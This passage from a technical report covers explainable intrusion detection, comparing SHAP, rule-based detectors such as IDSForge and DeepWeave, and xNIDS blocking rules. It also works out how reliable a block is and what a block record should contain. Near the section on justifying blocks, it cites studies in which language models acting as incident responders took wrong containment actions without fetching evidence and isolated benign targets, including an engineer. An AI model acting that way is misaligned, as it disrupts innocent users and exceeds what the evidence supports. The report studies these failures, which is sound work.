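Unlike ordinary attribution, EXP-SEC groups related features instead of treating them as separate causes, and it links the scores to traffic that the analyst can examine. In tests on leading neural detectors, it outperformed xNIDS, an earlier explanation method for such detectors, on measures designed for groups and overlaps. The two performed about the same on conventional measures of individual features, including accuracy, sparsity and stability.

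The gain is therefore specific to the problem EXP-SEC was built to solve. The translation also needs to be checked separately. A high score for the number of ports supports the statement "this source contacted unusually many ports", but "this source was looking for a way in" is a conclusion about its purpose. The company's own vulnerability scanner would fit only the first description.

### What a path, a reason and a score guarantee

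| Explanation | Result for the scanner | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Few completed connections, low request rate, many ports | The tree makes the same decision for every source that meets these conditions |
| Irreducible reason | Few completed connections, many ports | The decision stays the same whatever the other features are, and no condition is unnecessary |
| SHAP scores | +0.417, −0.083, +0.292 | If exact, they sum to the difference between the scanner's output and the baseline |

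The SHAP guarantee applies only to one source and one background. The operator can't use it to tell another client to expect the same treatment, or to identify a change that would certainly lift the block. LIME's weights lack even this guarantee because they come from a simplified model fitted to artificial examples.

In a forest, a path guarantees only one tree's vote. The paths from all the trees together guarantee the decision, but with 100 trees and ten tests per path, they could contain 1,000 tests. An irreducible reason also guarantees the decision, for both forests and neural networks, but finding one can take a long time.

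Operators can combine the two approaches by using the scores to choose a possible reason and a logic solver to check it. For the scanner, the two positive scores belong to few completed connections and many ports, and the solver confirms that these facts are enough for the block. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program can add another feature and try again. If the solver runs out of time, the operator still has the scores, but can't truthfully tell the scanner's owner that those facts alone were enough for the block.

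## Can a detector made of readable rules match a neural one?

An operator who could read the detector would have little need for SHAP scores or logic solvers. But many engineers assume that readability reduces accuracy, so a detector made of rules will miss more attacks or block more innocent traffic than a neural one.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the idea of an inevitable trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The argument concerns structured data with meaningful features, and a table of flow durations, packet counts and ports fits that description quite well. On such data, neural networks and tree ensembles often do no better than much simpler models when the features are carefully prepared.

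One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about equally accurate on data from one Florida county. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the example shows that a complicated model can be unnecessary, but not that rules can match a neural network. A project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid is closer to the work of a SOC. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

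Rudin also argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the original model could replace it. Her argument holds for surrogate trees, but an irreducible reason for a single block can be exact without replacing the neural network.

Readable models have costs of their own. The algorithm behind the three-rule list looks for the list that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

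where *λ* is the amount of accuracy the engineer would give up to have one rule fewer. The search is computationally hard in the worst case, and for intrusion detection the formula also needs adjusting. If *λ* is 0.01 and 100 flows in a million are malicious, a list that allows everything misclassifies only 0.01% of flows. Any blocking rule would add 0.01 to the total and remove at most 0.0001, so the best list has no blocking rules at all. Engineers therefore have to give missed attacks more weight or train on a larger share of them.

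Rudin thinks the extra effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, and suggests that for some of them, organisations should not deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also makes a weaker proposal, that anyone introducing a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A SOC could already ask a vendor for that comparison.

Later evidence doesn't support a general rule in either direction. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the interpretable model had a slightly lower AUC than the black box (0.900 against 0.917). AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It averages over every possible threshold, including many that would block far too much traffic, so it is a poor guide to accuracy at the strict thresholds that blocking needs.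 *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For classification, no method was reliably best, and those that search for small models took much longer to train. An engineer who wants a readable detector should expect to try several kinds.

For network traffic, Fu and colleagues made a direct comparison on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used set of recorded attacks and office traffic. They measured F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of alerts that are right) with recall *R* (the share of attacks detected):

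*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With eight features, a decision tree reached 99.4% and a Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, reached 96.3%. In another test on the same dataset, a Transformer that was pre-trained on encrypted traffic and read the packets' bytes reached 99.63%. So on this dataset, the choice of input seems to matter at least as much as the choice between a tree and a network.

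### Rules for normal traffic

IDSForge, the system that Fu and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a neural network to write rules and then runs the rules without it. It works as follows:

1. The network trains only on benign flows. For each one, it produces a lower and an upper limit for the features it considers useful. Given a web flow with 14 packets from the client and a mean packet length of 512 bytes, for example, it might return 9 to 22 packets and 430 to 610 bytes.
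2. Training pushes the limits in two directions. They have to be wide enough to cover similar benign flows that the network hasn't seen, but narrow enough to enclose many benign flows in little space. The network must also be able to reconstruct the original flow from random points within the limits.
3. A compiler groups the resulting ranges by destination server. It merges overlapping ranges without changing which flows they accept, and writes each range as a Suricata rule that lets matching traffic pass.
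4. A final rule for each server raises an alert for any flow that none of the other rules accepted.
5. To explain an alert, the software finds the nearest rule and lists the conditions that the flow violated. It scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and measures distance by the feature that is furthest outside its range.

IDSForge's F1 ranged from 98.79% to 99.89% on six public datasets, while the strongest competing detector that also learned only from benign traffic scored between 92.19% and 94.82%. IDSForge also needed little data, scoring 97.55% on attacks from the whole week of CIC-IDS2017 after training on one day of benign traffic. Two neural detectors that learn from labelled attacks scored 78.57% and 63.29% after the first day that contained attacks, because their training data did not yet include most of the attack types.

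The rules can't differ from the detector, because the neural network plays no part once they are running. Fu and colleagues contrast this with methods that extract rules from a separate neural detector. They tested two, and the better one, SCD-Tree, disagreed with its detector on 5.25% to 7.17% of flows. Trustee disagreed on 40% to 53%, but the test was hard for Trustee because every method had access only to benign traffic, and Trustee normally learns from examples of both benign and malicious traffic. IDSForge's 100% agreement score is true by definition, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

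The rules also run fast enough for many networks. On a 16-core server, Suricata ran them at 7.8 gigabits per second and added a median delay of 3.1 microseconds per packet. F1 fell by 0.69 to 2.11 percentage points, mainly because Suricata has to compute the features while a flow is still in progress. An operator who wanted to block traffic would face the same loss, since a block is most useful before the flow ends.

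### What the violated conditions explain

IDSForge produced 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS2017. Each is a short list of ranges that an engineer can read, edit or delete, but reading them all at 30 seconds each would take about 132 hours. Rudin accepts that a logical model can be large and still give small explanations of individual decisions. Those explanations are enough to review one block, but not to check the whole detector in advance.

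Even for one block, listing the conditions that the flow violated can give an incomplete explanation. Suppose a server has two rules. The first accepts page requests with 9 to 22 packets and a mean length of 430 to 610 bytes, and the second accepts downloads with 100 to 400 packets and a mean length of 1,200 to 1,460 bytes. A flow with 150 packets averaging 520 bytes matches neither. If the first rule is nearer, the explanation is that 150 packets is outside the range of 9 to 22. But the detector accepts downloads with 150 packets, so the packet count alone doesn't explain the alert. The full reason is that the flow has too many packets for a page request and its packets are too short for a download.

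An alert is the rule set's default decision, so a sufficient reason for one has to include a failed condition from each of the server's rules and can be long. The violated conditions instead show what change would have made the flow acceptable. Fu and colleagues prove that moving the features in those conditions into range is always enough, and that no smaller shift, measured by the feature that moves furthest, would work. An operator can use the size of this shift to judge how easily a flow could avoid the detector, and so can any attacker who sees it.

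*Genos* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that produced far fewer rules. It starts with an existing anomaly detector, divides the detector's feature space into regions with a tree, and probes each region with artificial flows to find where the detector's decision changes. The extracted rules agreed with the original detectors on 97.79% of samples and ran in a network switch at about 100 gigabits per second. On TON-IoT, a dataset of traffic from smart devices, each detector needed fewer than 30 rules, which an engineer could review in an afternoon. But the rules wrongly flagged about 2% of benign flows, compared with 0.5% for IDSForge on the same dataset. The comparison is loose because the two systems used different features and test samples, but it suggests there may still be a trade-off between accuracy and the number of rules someone has to read.

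Neither system names the attack. One flow that Genos flagged went to port 9000 and contained two packets. The nearest rule required a port no higher than 1883 and more than 116 packets. Li and colleagues inspected the packets and recognised an unsuccessful scan, but a misconfigured program that tried the wrong port and gave up could have produced the same explanation. A flow unlike the server's normal traffic is worth inspecting, but a new application or an unusual backup would fit that description as well as an attack would.

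One remedy is to have a person interpret a rule before it takes effect. *A Hybrid Approach for an Interpretable and Explainable Intrusion Detection System* (Dias, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) combines rules written by experts with rules suggested by a decision tree. In its example, the tree proposed a rule for machines that received more than 4.5 very large packets and at most 111.5 web packets. The tree couldn't determine what that pattern meant, so an engineer had to decide whether to accept the rule and which attack it indicated. The researchers tried the system only on a small sample file with five features, which shows that the procedure works but not how accurate it would be.

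### Could IDSForge block traffic?

Changing "alert" to "drop" in each server's final rule would make IDSForge block traffic. Suricata would then drop all traffic to those servers unless a rule allows it.

The high F1 scores are a poor guide to performance in deployment, because the test sets contained equal numbers of benign and malicious flows. On the three datasets that Fu and colleagues also tested in their original proportions, IDSForge wrongly flagged 0.10% to 0.50% of benign flows. With a million flows a day and 100 attacks, as in the earlier example, only about 2% to 9% of its blocks would be correct. The TON-IoT detector's F1 would fall from 99.48% to about 4% on this traffic.

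Corrections from operators can lower the false-positive rate. When false positives on traffic that operators have checked exceed a set limit, IDSForge retrains and adds rules for the newly confirmed benign flows. The default limit is 1%, and that rate across all benign traffic would mean about 10,000 wrong blocks a day on the example network. Updates never block a flow that the old rules allowed. This protects legitimate users from new errors, but if an operator mistakenly confirms an attack as benign, later updates will keep allowing it until someone edits the rules.

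### Rules combined with a neural prediction

DeepWeave keeps a neural network in the running detector and adds rules that refer to particular attacks. Saad, Bardhi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEAVE*, learn these rules from labelled traffic. For each type of attack, a program finds the features that differ most from benign traffic and sets thresholds at chosen points in the benign range, such as the value that only 0.5% of benign flows exceed. It combines up to three such conditions into a rule, tests the rule on separate data, and gives it one of three roles:

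- A sufficient rule can identify its attack alone. At least 90% of its matches must be correct, and it may match at most 1.5% of benign traffic.
- A helper rule is broader and counts only as support for the neural prediction. It must catch at least 35% of the attack's examples and may match up to 5% of benign traffic.
- A disqualifier counts against a type of attack, usually because the traffic fits another type better.

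"Sufficient" means something weaker here than in "sufficient reason", because the detector can combine the rule with other evidence and reach a different decision.

The operator chooses how to combine the rules with the neural network. Under the policy called Guarded, an attack label needs both a neural prediction and a matching rule for the same attack. If *N*, *S* and *H* are the probabilities of the neural prediction, a sufficient rule and a helper rule, and the three are independent, the support for the attack is

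*N* × [1 − (1 − *S*)(1 − *H*)]

With *N* = 0.9, *S* = 0.8 and *H* = 0.5, that is 0.81. Under another policy, Anchored, a sufficient rule can also raise an alert without the neural network. Under both policies, DeepWeave keeps the chain of conditions, rules and neural predictions that produced the alert, and shows the operator the most influential ones.

DeepWeave replaces the sharp test at many thresholds with a smooth curve, so a condition counts as half satisfied when the value is exactly at the threshold. An operator can still name the feature and the threshold behind an alert, but can't promise that traffic just below the threshold would have passed.

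The next table gives the results for classifying single packets. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare attacks count as much as common ones. The false-positive rate is the share of benign packets that the detector labels as any kind of attack.

| Detector | Macro-F1, 50 labels per attack | False positives | Macro-F1, 5,000 labels per attack | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
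| Neural network alone | 0.632 | 7.5% | 0.863 | 1.3% |
| Rules alone | 0.725 | 4.6% | 0.857 | 0.7% |
| Random forest | 0.884 | 1.7% | 0.995 | under 0.05% |
| DeepWeave, Guarded | 0.924 | 0.8% | 0.916 | 0.1% |
| DeepWeave, Anchored | 0.977 | 0.1% | 0.985 | under 0.05% |

With 50 labelled packets per attack, adding rules under the Guarded policy raised macro-F1 from 0.632 to 0.924 and cut false positives from 7.5% to 0.8%. With 5,000 packets per attack, an ordinary random forest did slightly better than either version of DeepWeave.

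The advantage with few labels is also smaller than it appears. Saad and colleagues learned the rules once, from a larger pool of labelled traffic, and reused them in every test, so DeepWeave had information that the neural network and the forest lacked. They say the result assumes a stock of historical knowledge, which many SOCs have for old attacks but not for new ones. People also removed rules that seemed tied to quirks of the recordings. In a separate trial on flows, with 500 labels per attack and no such review, rules generated from data alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.430, compared with 0.841 for the existing rules. Rules proposed by language models scored 0.703 and 0.767.

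### How much of an alert the rules explain

DeepWeave attributed every attack alert in its tests to at least one named rule. Sufficient rules decided 84.5% of the alerts with five labelled flows per attack, but only 46.3% with 500. Helper rules, which need the neural network's agreement, accounted for most of the change. As the detector improves, more of its reasons include a neural probability that no one can interpret. Helper rules are also weaker evidence. In one test, only 59% of the alerts attributed to the helper rule for botnet traffic were correct, compared with 99% for the main rules for denial-of-service attacks.

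Saad and colleagues report that the detector's explanations were much more stable than SHAP's. When they retrained the detector five times, it gave the same leading rule for 96.4% of flows, whereas SHAP gave the same leading feature for the neural network on only 18.8%. Stability helps an operator who has to defend similar blocks consistently. But the rules stayed fixed during retraining, and picking the same rule from a short list is easier than picking the same feature from 79.

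The rules made some attacks harder to disguise. In a simulated test, attackers could delay, pad or add packets. Averaged over five types of attack, they evaded the neural network 47.3% of the time, DeepWeave's Guarded version 25.3% of the time, and the rules alone 10.0% of the time. The rules rely heavily on ports and flags, which the simulated attackers couldn't change, but a real botnet's owner can often choose a different port.

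### Packets, flows and the threshold for blocking

A per-packet false-positive rate of 0.8% isn't comparable with the per-flow rates in the earlier examples. If a benign flow has 100 packets and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one packet triggers an alert is 1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>, or about 55%. Packets in the same flow resemble one another, so errors probably cluster and the true figure would be lower. Still, an operator who dropped a flow after one suspicious packet would interrupt far more than 0.8% of the longer flows.

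When DeepWeave classified whole flows, the Guarded version wrongly flagged 1.1% of benign ones with 50 labels per attack and 0.7% with 5,000. Either rate would produce thousands of wrong blocks a day on the example network, where 99% of blocks are correct only if the detector wrongly flags no more than one benign flow in a million. The packet table's "under 0.05%" rates could be anywhere from zero to 500 in a million, so they don't show whether a detector meets that limit.

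The way DeepWeave chooses rules makes the limit hard to meet. It sets its strictest upper threshold at a value that 0.1% of benign flows exceed, so a rule with a single condition of this kind could never meet the limit. DeepWeave also requires 90% of a rule's matches to be correct, which is easier on CIC-IDS2017, where attacks make up about 20% of the test flows, than on a live network, where they are much rarer.

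### From recorded traffic to a live network

These benchmarks show that readable rules can separate recorded attacks from recorded benign traffic about as well as neural networks. Both projects used public data, and similar results on several datasets are stronger evidence than a single high score.

However, the recordings are short and narrow. CIC-IDS2017 covers five days and 25 users, and some of its features distinguish attacks for reasons unrelated to the attacks. Fu and colleagues tested on a tenth of each dataset, which for CIC-IDS2017 is about 227,000 benign flows. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on those flows would show only that its false-alarm rate was probably below 13 in a million. Fu and colleagues leave tests on large-scale production traffic to future work. Saad and colleagues warn that public benchmarks don't include long-term changes in traffic, failing sensors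 or new applications.

Training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another is closer to deploying it. Saad and colleagues trained DeepWeave on office traffic and tested it on traffic from smart devices. They kept the structure of its rules and reset the thresholds using benign traffic from the new network. DeepWeave did 14% better than the neural network alone before either had seen labelled attacks from the new network, but worse than a detector trained on that network from the start.

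An operator can learn more by running the rules on live traffic in simulation mode and counting what each would have blocked. DeepWeave's sufficient rules suit this trial because the operator can turn on blocking for the few that make almost no mistakes and leave the rest as alerts. IDSForge is harder to introduce gradually because its blocks would all come from each server's final rule. The operator would have to start with servers whose normal traffic varies little.

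## What must an explanation contain to justify a block?

An operator who changes a rule from "alert" to "drop" has to explain both why the detector judged the traffic malicious and why this action, against this target and for this long, is the right response. A decision tree's path explains only the judgement. The scanner's path shows that it completed few connections and contacted many ports, which is equally compatible with dropping one flow, blocking its address for ten minutes or blocking it for a year.

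A system can identify an attack correctly and still take the wrong action. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four language models as incident responders, and all of them identified the real threat when they acted. But GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 33 of its 40 test episodes, and only 37.5% of its containment actions came after it had fetched trusted evidence about the target. Newer models have since replaced these four, but for any detector, recognising an attack is separate from choosing what to block.

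### How xNIDS explains a neural detector

Wei and colleagues illustrate that gap with a detector that outputs a score of 0.2 and the label "malicious", leaving the operator to decide whether to block the flow or the host. Their system, xNIDS (2023), was to their knowledge the first to turn explanations of neural detectors into blocking rules.

Neural detectors often judge a packet partly by the packets before it. An attacker who scans a network may use several protocols, for example, but each packet contains only one of them. In the datasets that Wei and colleagues used, between 26% and 36% of the anomalous inputs didn't contain enough information by themselves for a useful explanation. xNIDS therefore includes earlier inputs, in four steps:

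1. It runs the detector on the current input and some number of earlier ones. If the score differs from the original by 0.01 or more, it doubles that number, and otherwise it halves it, for at most ten rounds.
2. It tries leaving out all the inputs from one host, then all those of one protocol, and checks that the score stays within the same limit.
3. It creates artificial variants of the remaining inputs, choosing recent ones more often because they usually influence the score more.
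4. It fits a weighted sum of the features to the detector's scores for these variants. The features with the largest weights become the explanation.

The fourth step resembles LIME, but xNIDS also sorts related features into groups. A TCP source port, for instance, means nothing unless the packet uses TCP. The fitting method, called sparse group lasso, looks for the weights *β* that minimise

error + (1 − *α*)*λ* Σ<sub>*q*</sub> √*p*<sub>*q*</sub> ‖*β*<sub>*q*</sub>‖ + *αλ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*β*<sub>*i*</sub>|

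Here *p*<sub>*q*</sub> is the number of features in group *q*, and ‖*β*<sub>*q*</sub>‖ is the overall size of that group's weights. The middle term removes whole groups that contribute little, and the last term removes single features. A larger *λ* gives a shorter explanation. Wei and colleagues set *α* to 0.05, which puts most of the penalty on groups.

The faithfulness test changed up to ten of each input's most important features and measured how quickly the detector's accuracy fell. It set the features to zero in malicious inputs and replaced them with values from the nearest anomaly in benign inputs. Accuracy falls quickly if an explanation has found the features that matter, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better.

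| Detector | xNIDS | LRP | LIME | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.316 | 0.409 | 0.509 | 0.608 | 0.643 | 0.830 |
| ODDS | 0.325 | 0.427 | 0.531 | 0.618 | 0.578 | 0.856 |
| RNN-IDS | 0.430 | 0.507 | 0.770 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.525 |
| AE-IDS | 0.331 | 0.438 | 0.521 | 0.623 | 0.593 | 0.748 |

xNIDS did best on all four detectors. LRP, which traces a network's output back through its layers, came second each time. LEMNA was built for security software, but it assumes that neighbouring features matter about equally. In a packet header the TCP and UDP features may be neighbours, yet a packet never uses both. The test has the weakness described earlier for LIME, since setting features to zero can produce traffic that couldn't exist.

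xNIDS was also more consistent. When Wei and colleagues repeated the explanation of the same input, between 81% and 91% of the top features stayed the same, compared with at most 64% for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. An operator who may have to defend a block months later needs that consistency, though it doesn't make the weights a sufficient reason for the decision.

### From important features to a blocking rule

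xNIDS next decides how much traffic a rule should cover. It counts the largest number of packets that share an address, a port or a protocol. If the port or protocol count is the highest, it assumes that several machines are involved and chooses a multi-host rule. If the packets come mainly from one host, the choice depends on the explanation: several important ports or protocols lead to a rule for the whole host, and otherwise the rule covers only the flow.

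The scanner would probably get a host rule, because one address contacted hundreds of ports. This is sensible for a scan, since each probe opens a new flow and dropping one flow would stop only one probe. But the counts don't show whether the address belongs to one machine or is shared by 500 subscribers.

The operator can adjust the result in two ways. A whitelist protects critical services from every other rule. A block strategy then makes the response narrower or wider:

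- Passive blocking restricts every rule to malicious flows.
- Assertive blocking keeps the scope that xNIDS chose.
- Aggressive blocking turns flow rules into host rules.

In one of the paper's examples, the important features were TCP, the flag that marks a connection request, and one address. xNIDS chose a flow rule, but the operator had selected the aggressive strategy, so the final rule dropped everything from that address for 600 seconds. With the passive strategy, the same explanation would have produced a much narrower block. The explanation therefore can't fully justify the block, because the block's scope also depended on the operator's choice of strategy.

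Each finished rule has four parts. The entity specifies the traffic by properties such as address, port, protocol and flags. The action is usually to drop or allow it. The priority determines which rule applies when several match, and the timeout determines when the rule expires.

For a flood of connection requests, xNIDS generated a rule that dropped only such requests from the attacker to the victim. For a scan, it blocked the infected device's network and hardware addresses for as long as possible. For an attack that abused SSDP, a protocol that devices use to find one another, it closed port 1900 to everyone but added a higher-priority rule that let a benign machine keep using the port.

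These rules convert completely to OpenFlow, a standard for controlling network switches, but only partly to the iptables and pfSense firewalls and the Squid web proxy, where xNIDS can't set a custom priority or timeout. An operator using one of those three tools needs another way to end the block on time.

### How well the generated rules worked

Wei and colleagues tested the rules on two of their three datasets, because the third lacked the necessary traffic details. On average, the passive strategy blocked 74.3% of malicious traffic and 0.3% of benign traffic, while the assertive strategy blocked 95.7% and 1.5%. The aggressive strategy blocked slightly more malicious traffic (97.3%) but much more benign traffic, because infected machines often send both. Wei and colleagues advise against using it except during intense attacks.

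Wei and colleagues then looked for the causes of the wrong blocks. In one group of errors, the detector had flagged 137,583 benign samples from infected hosts, and the rules had blocked 136,425 of them. They narrowed the rules to block only the hosts' connection-request floods. The detector still made all 137,583 errors, but the rules no longer blocked any of those samples.

Other errors required changes to the detector. For kinds of benign traffic it hadn't seen before, retraining cut wrongly blocked samples from 35,562 to 1,141. Errors on benign traffic with disturbed timing were harder to fix, and 15,369 of 44,371 wrong blocks remained. After all the corrections, the passive and assertive strategies blocked less than 0.04% of benign traffic. These rates cover traffic only while a rule is active, so they can't be compared with the per-flow error rates in earlier sections.

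More than 90% of the explanations took under 600 milliseconds, and writing a rule took another 25 milliseconds on average. The example flooder, at 900 requests per second, would send about 560 requests in 625 milliseconds. This delay is acceptable for a block that lasts several minutes, but too long to stop a short flow.

### What later systems changed

In *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025) start with versions of attacks altered so that a neural detector classifies them as benign. They then use a decision tree to summarise the differences between the original and altered attacks as rules. One rule, for a type of flood, combined limits on header length, protocol number and variation in idle time with conditions on several packet flags. Such rules describe a whole group of attacks, whereas xNIDS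 explains one detection at a time. Galwaduge and Samarabandu didn't test how well the rules filter traffic.

IDSForge needs no translation step because its rules are the detector. But it responds the same way to every flow that matches no rule, so Fu and colleagues leave the scope and duration of any block to the operator.

Other researchers have used language models to recommend a response. Islam and Saha (2026), in *From Detection to Response*, argue that detectors fail to tell analysts what to do next. Their system classifies a flow with neural networks, then has a language model write a report using retrieved reference documents. These reports scored better than those of a language model without the documents, but the scores came from automated measures of the text, which don't test whether the advice would stop an attack or cut off a legitimate user.

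### Why a path isn't a firewall rule

The conditions on a decision tree's path can't always be copied straight into a firewall. A basic firewall rule matches properties of each packet, such as addresses, ports and protocol. It can't check whether a source completed 2% of its connections and contacted 340 ports, because those figures describe many packets. The firewall therefore needs a target to block, usually the source's address.

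The tree path describes what a source did during a past period, while the resulting firewall rule drops whatever the address sends next, including ordinary web requests. The tree gives the same decision to every source that meets the path's conditions, but that guarantee doesn't cover these later packets or traffic from other people who share the address.

Timing is another obstacle, because a flow's total duration and average packet length aren't final until the flow ends. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) explains that flow-measuring software closes a record when it sees a packet ending the connection, when the flow has been idle for long enough, or when an active flow reaches a time limit. The software may also close records early if it runs out of memory, which distorts their statistics. If a tree waits for the finished record, its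 result can justify action against the next flow but comes too late to stop the one measured.

A detector that acts before a flow ends works from different values than one that waits for the complete flow. In *Early-Stage Anomaly Detection*, Pekar and Jozsa (2024) trained a random forest on complete flows from one day of CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on flows cut short. Precision and recall fell by up to 30%, and the forest needed about seven packets to remain reliable. Forests trained and tested on equally incomplete flows generally still performed well. An engineer who wants to block at the seventh packet should therefore train the tree on the first seven packets of each flow, so that its thresholds refer to values available by then.

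Detection and blocking can also work on different units of traffic. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu, Koshovyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a denial-of-service detector built with the telecoms company Ericsson. The detector divides time into windows and averages 80 per-flow features over all the flows in each window, but the filter drops individual packets inside the Linux kernel. An alarm about an average doesn't identify which packets to drop, so the system also computes averages for each source address.

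### How reliable is the leaf?

Even a perfectly clear path may end in a leaf that is often wrong. Suppose 30 test cases reached the leaf that blocked the scanner, and all 30 were malicious. The observed error rate is zero, but a leaf with a real error rate *e* would still get 30 cases right with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>30</sup>. The highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

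*e* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 9.5%

So the evidence is compatible with nearly one in ten blocks being wrong. To lower the limit to 1%, the operator would need 299 cases, all malicious.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that future traffic resembles them. Thirty scans by the same tool on the same afternoon are closer to one case than to thirty. The cases also have to come from data that the learning algorithm didn't use. The algorithm keeps splitting until the leaves are as pure as possible, so a leaf's perfect record on the training examples is partly a result of the splitting.

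Choosing leaves by their test results causes a similar problem. A leaf with a true error rate of 10% has about a 4% chance of classifying all 30 of its test cases correctly. If a tree has 20 such leaves, there is a 58% chance that at least one makes no test errors. An operator who picks error-free leaves for automatic blocking should check them again on new traffic.

The base rate matters even more. A leaf might be right 99% of the time on a dataset where 20% of flows are malicious. If it matched the same proportions of malicious and benign flows on a network where one flow in 10,000 is malicious, it would be right only about 4% of the time. The record of a block should therefore include where the test cases came from as well as how many there were.

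### Matching the evidence to the action

A leaf must be more reliable when a wrong action would do more harm. Under the threshold from earlier in the report, if a wrong block does *c* times as much harm as a missed attack, the highest acceptable error rate is 1/(1 + *c*). The next table uses invented values of *c* and the same 95% confidence as before.

| Action | Harm if wrong, compared with a missed attack | Highest acceptable error rate | Malicious cases needed, with no benign ones |
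|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one flow that the client can reopen | 0.1 | 91% | 2 |
| Block an outside address for ten minutes | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| Block an outside address for a day | 10 | 9.1% | 32 |
| Isolate a hospital's database server | 100 | 1.0% | 302 |

The 30 cases in the scanner's leaf are enough to support a ten-minute block but slightly too few to support a day-long one. These case counts are minimums, since real test cases are rarely independent.

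A mistaken action does less harm if someone can quickly undo it. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a response system that may take only reversible actions by itself, such as ending a live session, and needs human approval for irreversible ones, such as wiping data. The system must attach a reversal script to every action it proposes. Before containing anything, it tries the command on a simulated copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server, which other machines need to look up addresses.

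*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) combines reversibility and reach in one score. It concerns repairs to failing software, but the same reasoning applies to blocks:

score = 1 − (*B* / *B*<sub>max</sub>) × (1 − *r*)

*B* is how much of the system the action would affect, *B*<sub>max</sub> is the largest such value among the actions being considered, and *r* is how easily someone can reverse the action, from 0 to 1. The system acts alone if the score is at least 0.6. A rate limit has an *r* of 0.45, so if it affects 500 users and no other option affects more, it scores 0.45 and goes to a person. But if another option would affect 5,000 users, the same rate limit scores 0.945 and takes effect automatically, although its effect on the 500 users is the same. An operator adapting this score to network blocks should therefore replace *B*<sub>max</sub> with a fixed maximum. The score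 also leaves out how likely the judgement is to be right, so it can't replace the leaf's error rate.

A detector's stated confidence is also a poor substitute for that rate. In a simulation, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) let a language model isolate targets whenever its confidence in a "malicious" verdict was at least 80%. Two of its 16 actions a day hit benign targets, including an engineer who was working on an incident. Raising the threshold to 95% left 1.3 wrong actions out of 14 a day, or about 9%, when the stated confidence would suggest at most 5%. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to measure errors directly.

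In the simulation, the median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert, and automation cut it to 8.9. But the automated policy contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 under full review, partly because the model dismissed some attacks as benign. The paper recommends automatic action only for a narrow set of cases with high confidence and limited reach.

Choosing those cases takes more than security expertise. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from government cyber agencies, covers software that carries out planned responses to security events. It suggests that security staff identify what to automate, developers assess the effect on the organisation's own services, and lawyers or compliance experts assess the regulatory consequences. It warns that a badly configured platform may misclassify normal behaviour as an incident and disrupt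 services.

### A complete record for the scanner

*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) recommends that an AI system justify containment by providing concrete evidence such as log records, weighing data security against availability and business continuity, and predicting what would happen without action. The following record, with invented details, does this for the scanner and adds information from the tree.

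| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Target | Outside address 203.0.113.45 |
| Decision | Tree version 14, "block" at test 3, 10:42:30 |
| Measured values and thresholds, 10:42:00 to 10:42:30 | Completed 7 of 360 attempts, or 2% (threshold: below 10%). Contacted 340 ports (threshold: above 50). Sent 12 requests per second (threshold: above 200, not met). |
| Irreducible reason | Fewer than 10% of attempts completed, and more than 50 ports contacted |
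| What would reverse the decision | Completing at least 10% of attempts, or contacting no more than 50 ports |
| Reliability of the leaf | 30 malicious cases out of 30 in last month's reviewed traffic, none used in training. Error rate up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. |
| Action and scope | Drop new connections from this address to the company's public servers. Dropping single flows would stop only one probe each. No evidence supports blocking neighbouring addresses. |
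| Duration | Ten minutes, then automatic removal |
| Expected effect | Without a block, the source may find an open service to attack. If the block is wrong, one outside user can't open new connections to the servers for ten minutes. |
| Exemptions checked | Not the company's vulnerability scanner, a partner, a monitoring service or a known shared address |
| How to undo it | Delete firewall rule 8812 and confirm that a new connection succeeds. Any analyst on duty may do this. |

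The request rate appears only among the measurements, where an analyst can still use it to rule out a flood. The exemptions matter because the tree doesn't test for them, so a monitoring service that contacts 60 ports and finds most of them closed would meet the same two conditions.

When a block expires automatically, the detector should discard measurements from the blocked period and judge the source only on what it does afterwards. While the block is active, none of the source's new connections can complete, so its completion rate falls towards zero whatever it is doing. If the detector counted those attempts, a harmless client that kept retrying would always meet the condition in test 1, and failures caused by the block would help justify renewing it.

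The record also has to outlast the data behind it. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* suggests, as a starting point, keeping logs of security events for at least a year but logs that only provide context for 90 days. If the record only linked to the flow data, an auditor who opened it after six months might find the reason for the block but not the 360 connection attempts that supported it. The operator should therefore copy the measured values into the record when the block begins, along with the tree version and the list of exemptions then in force.

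## Do explanations help analysts make and defend the right decision?

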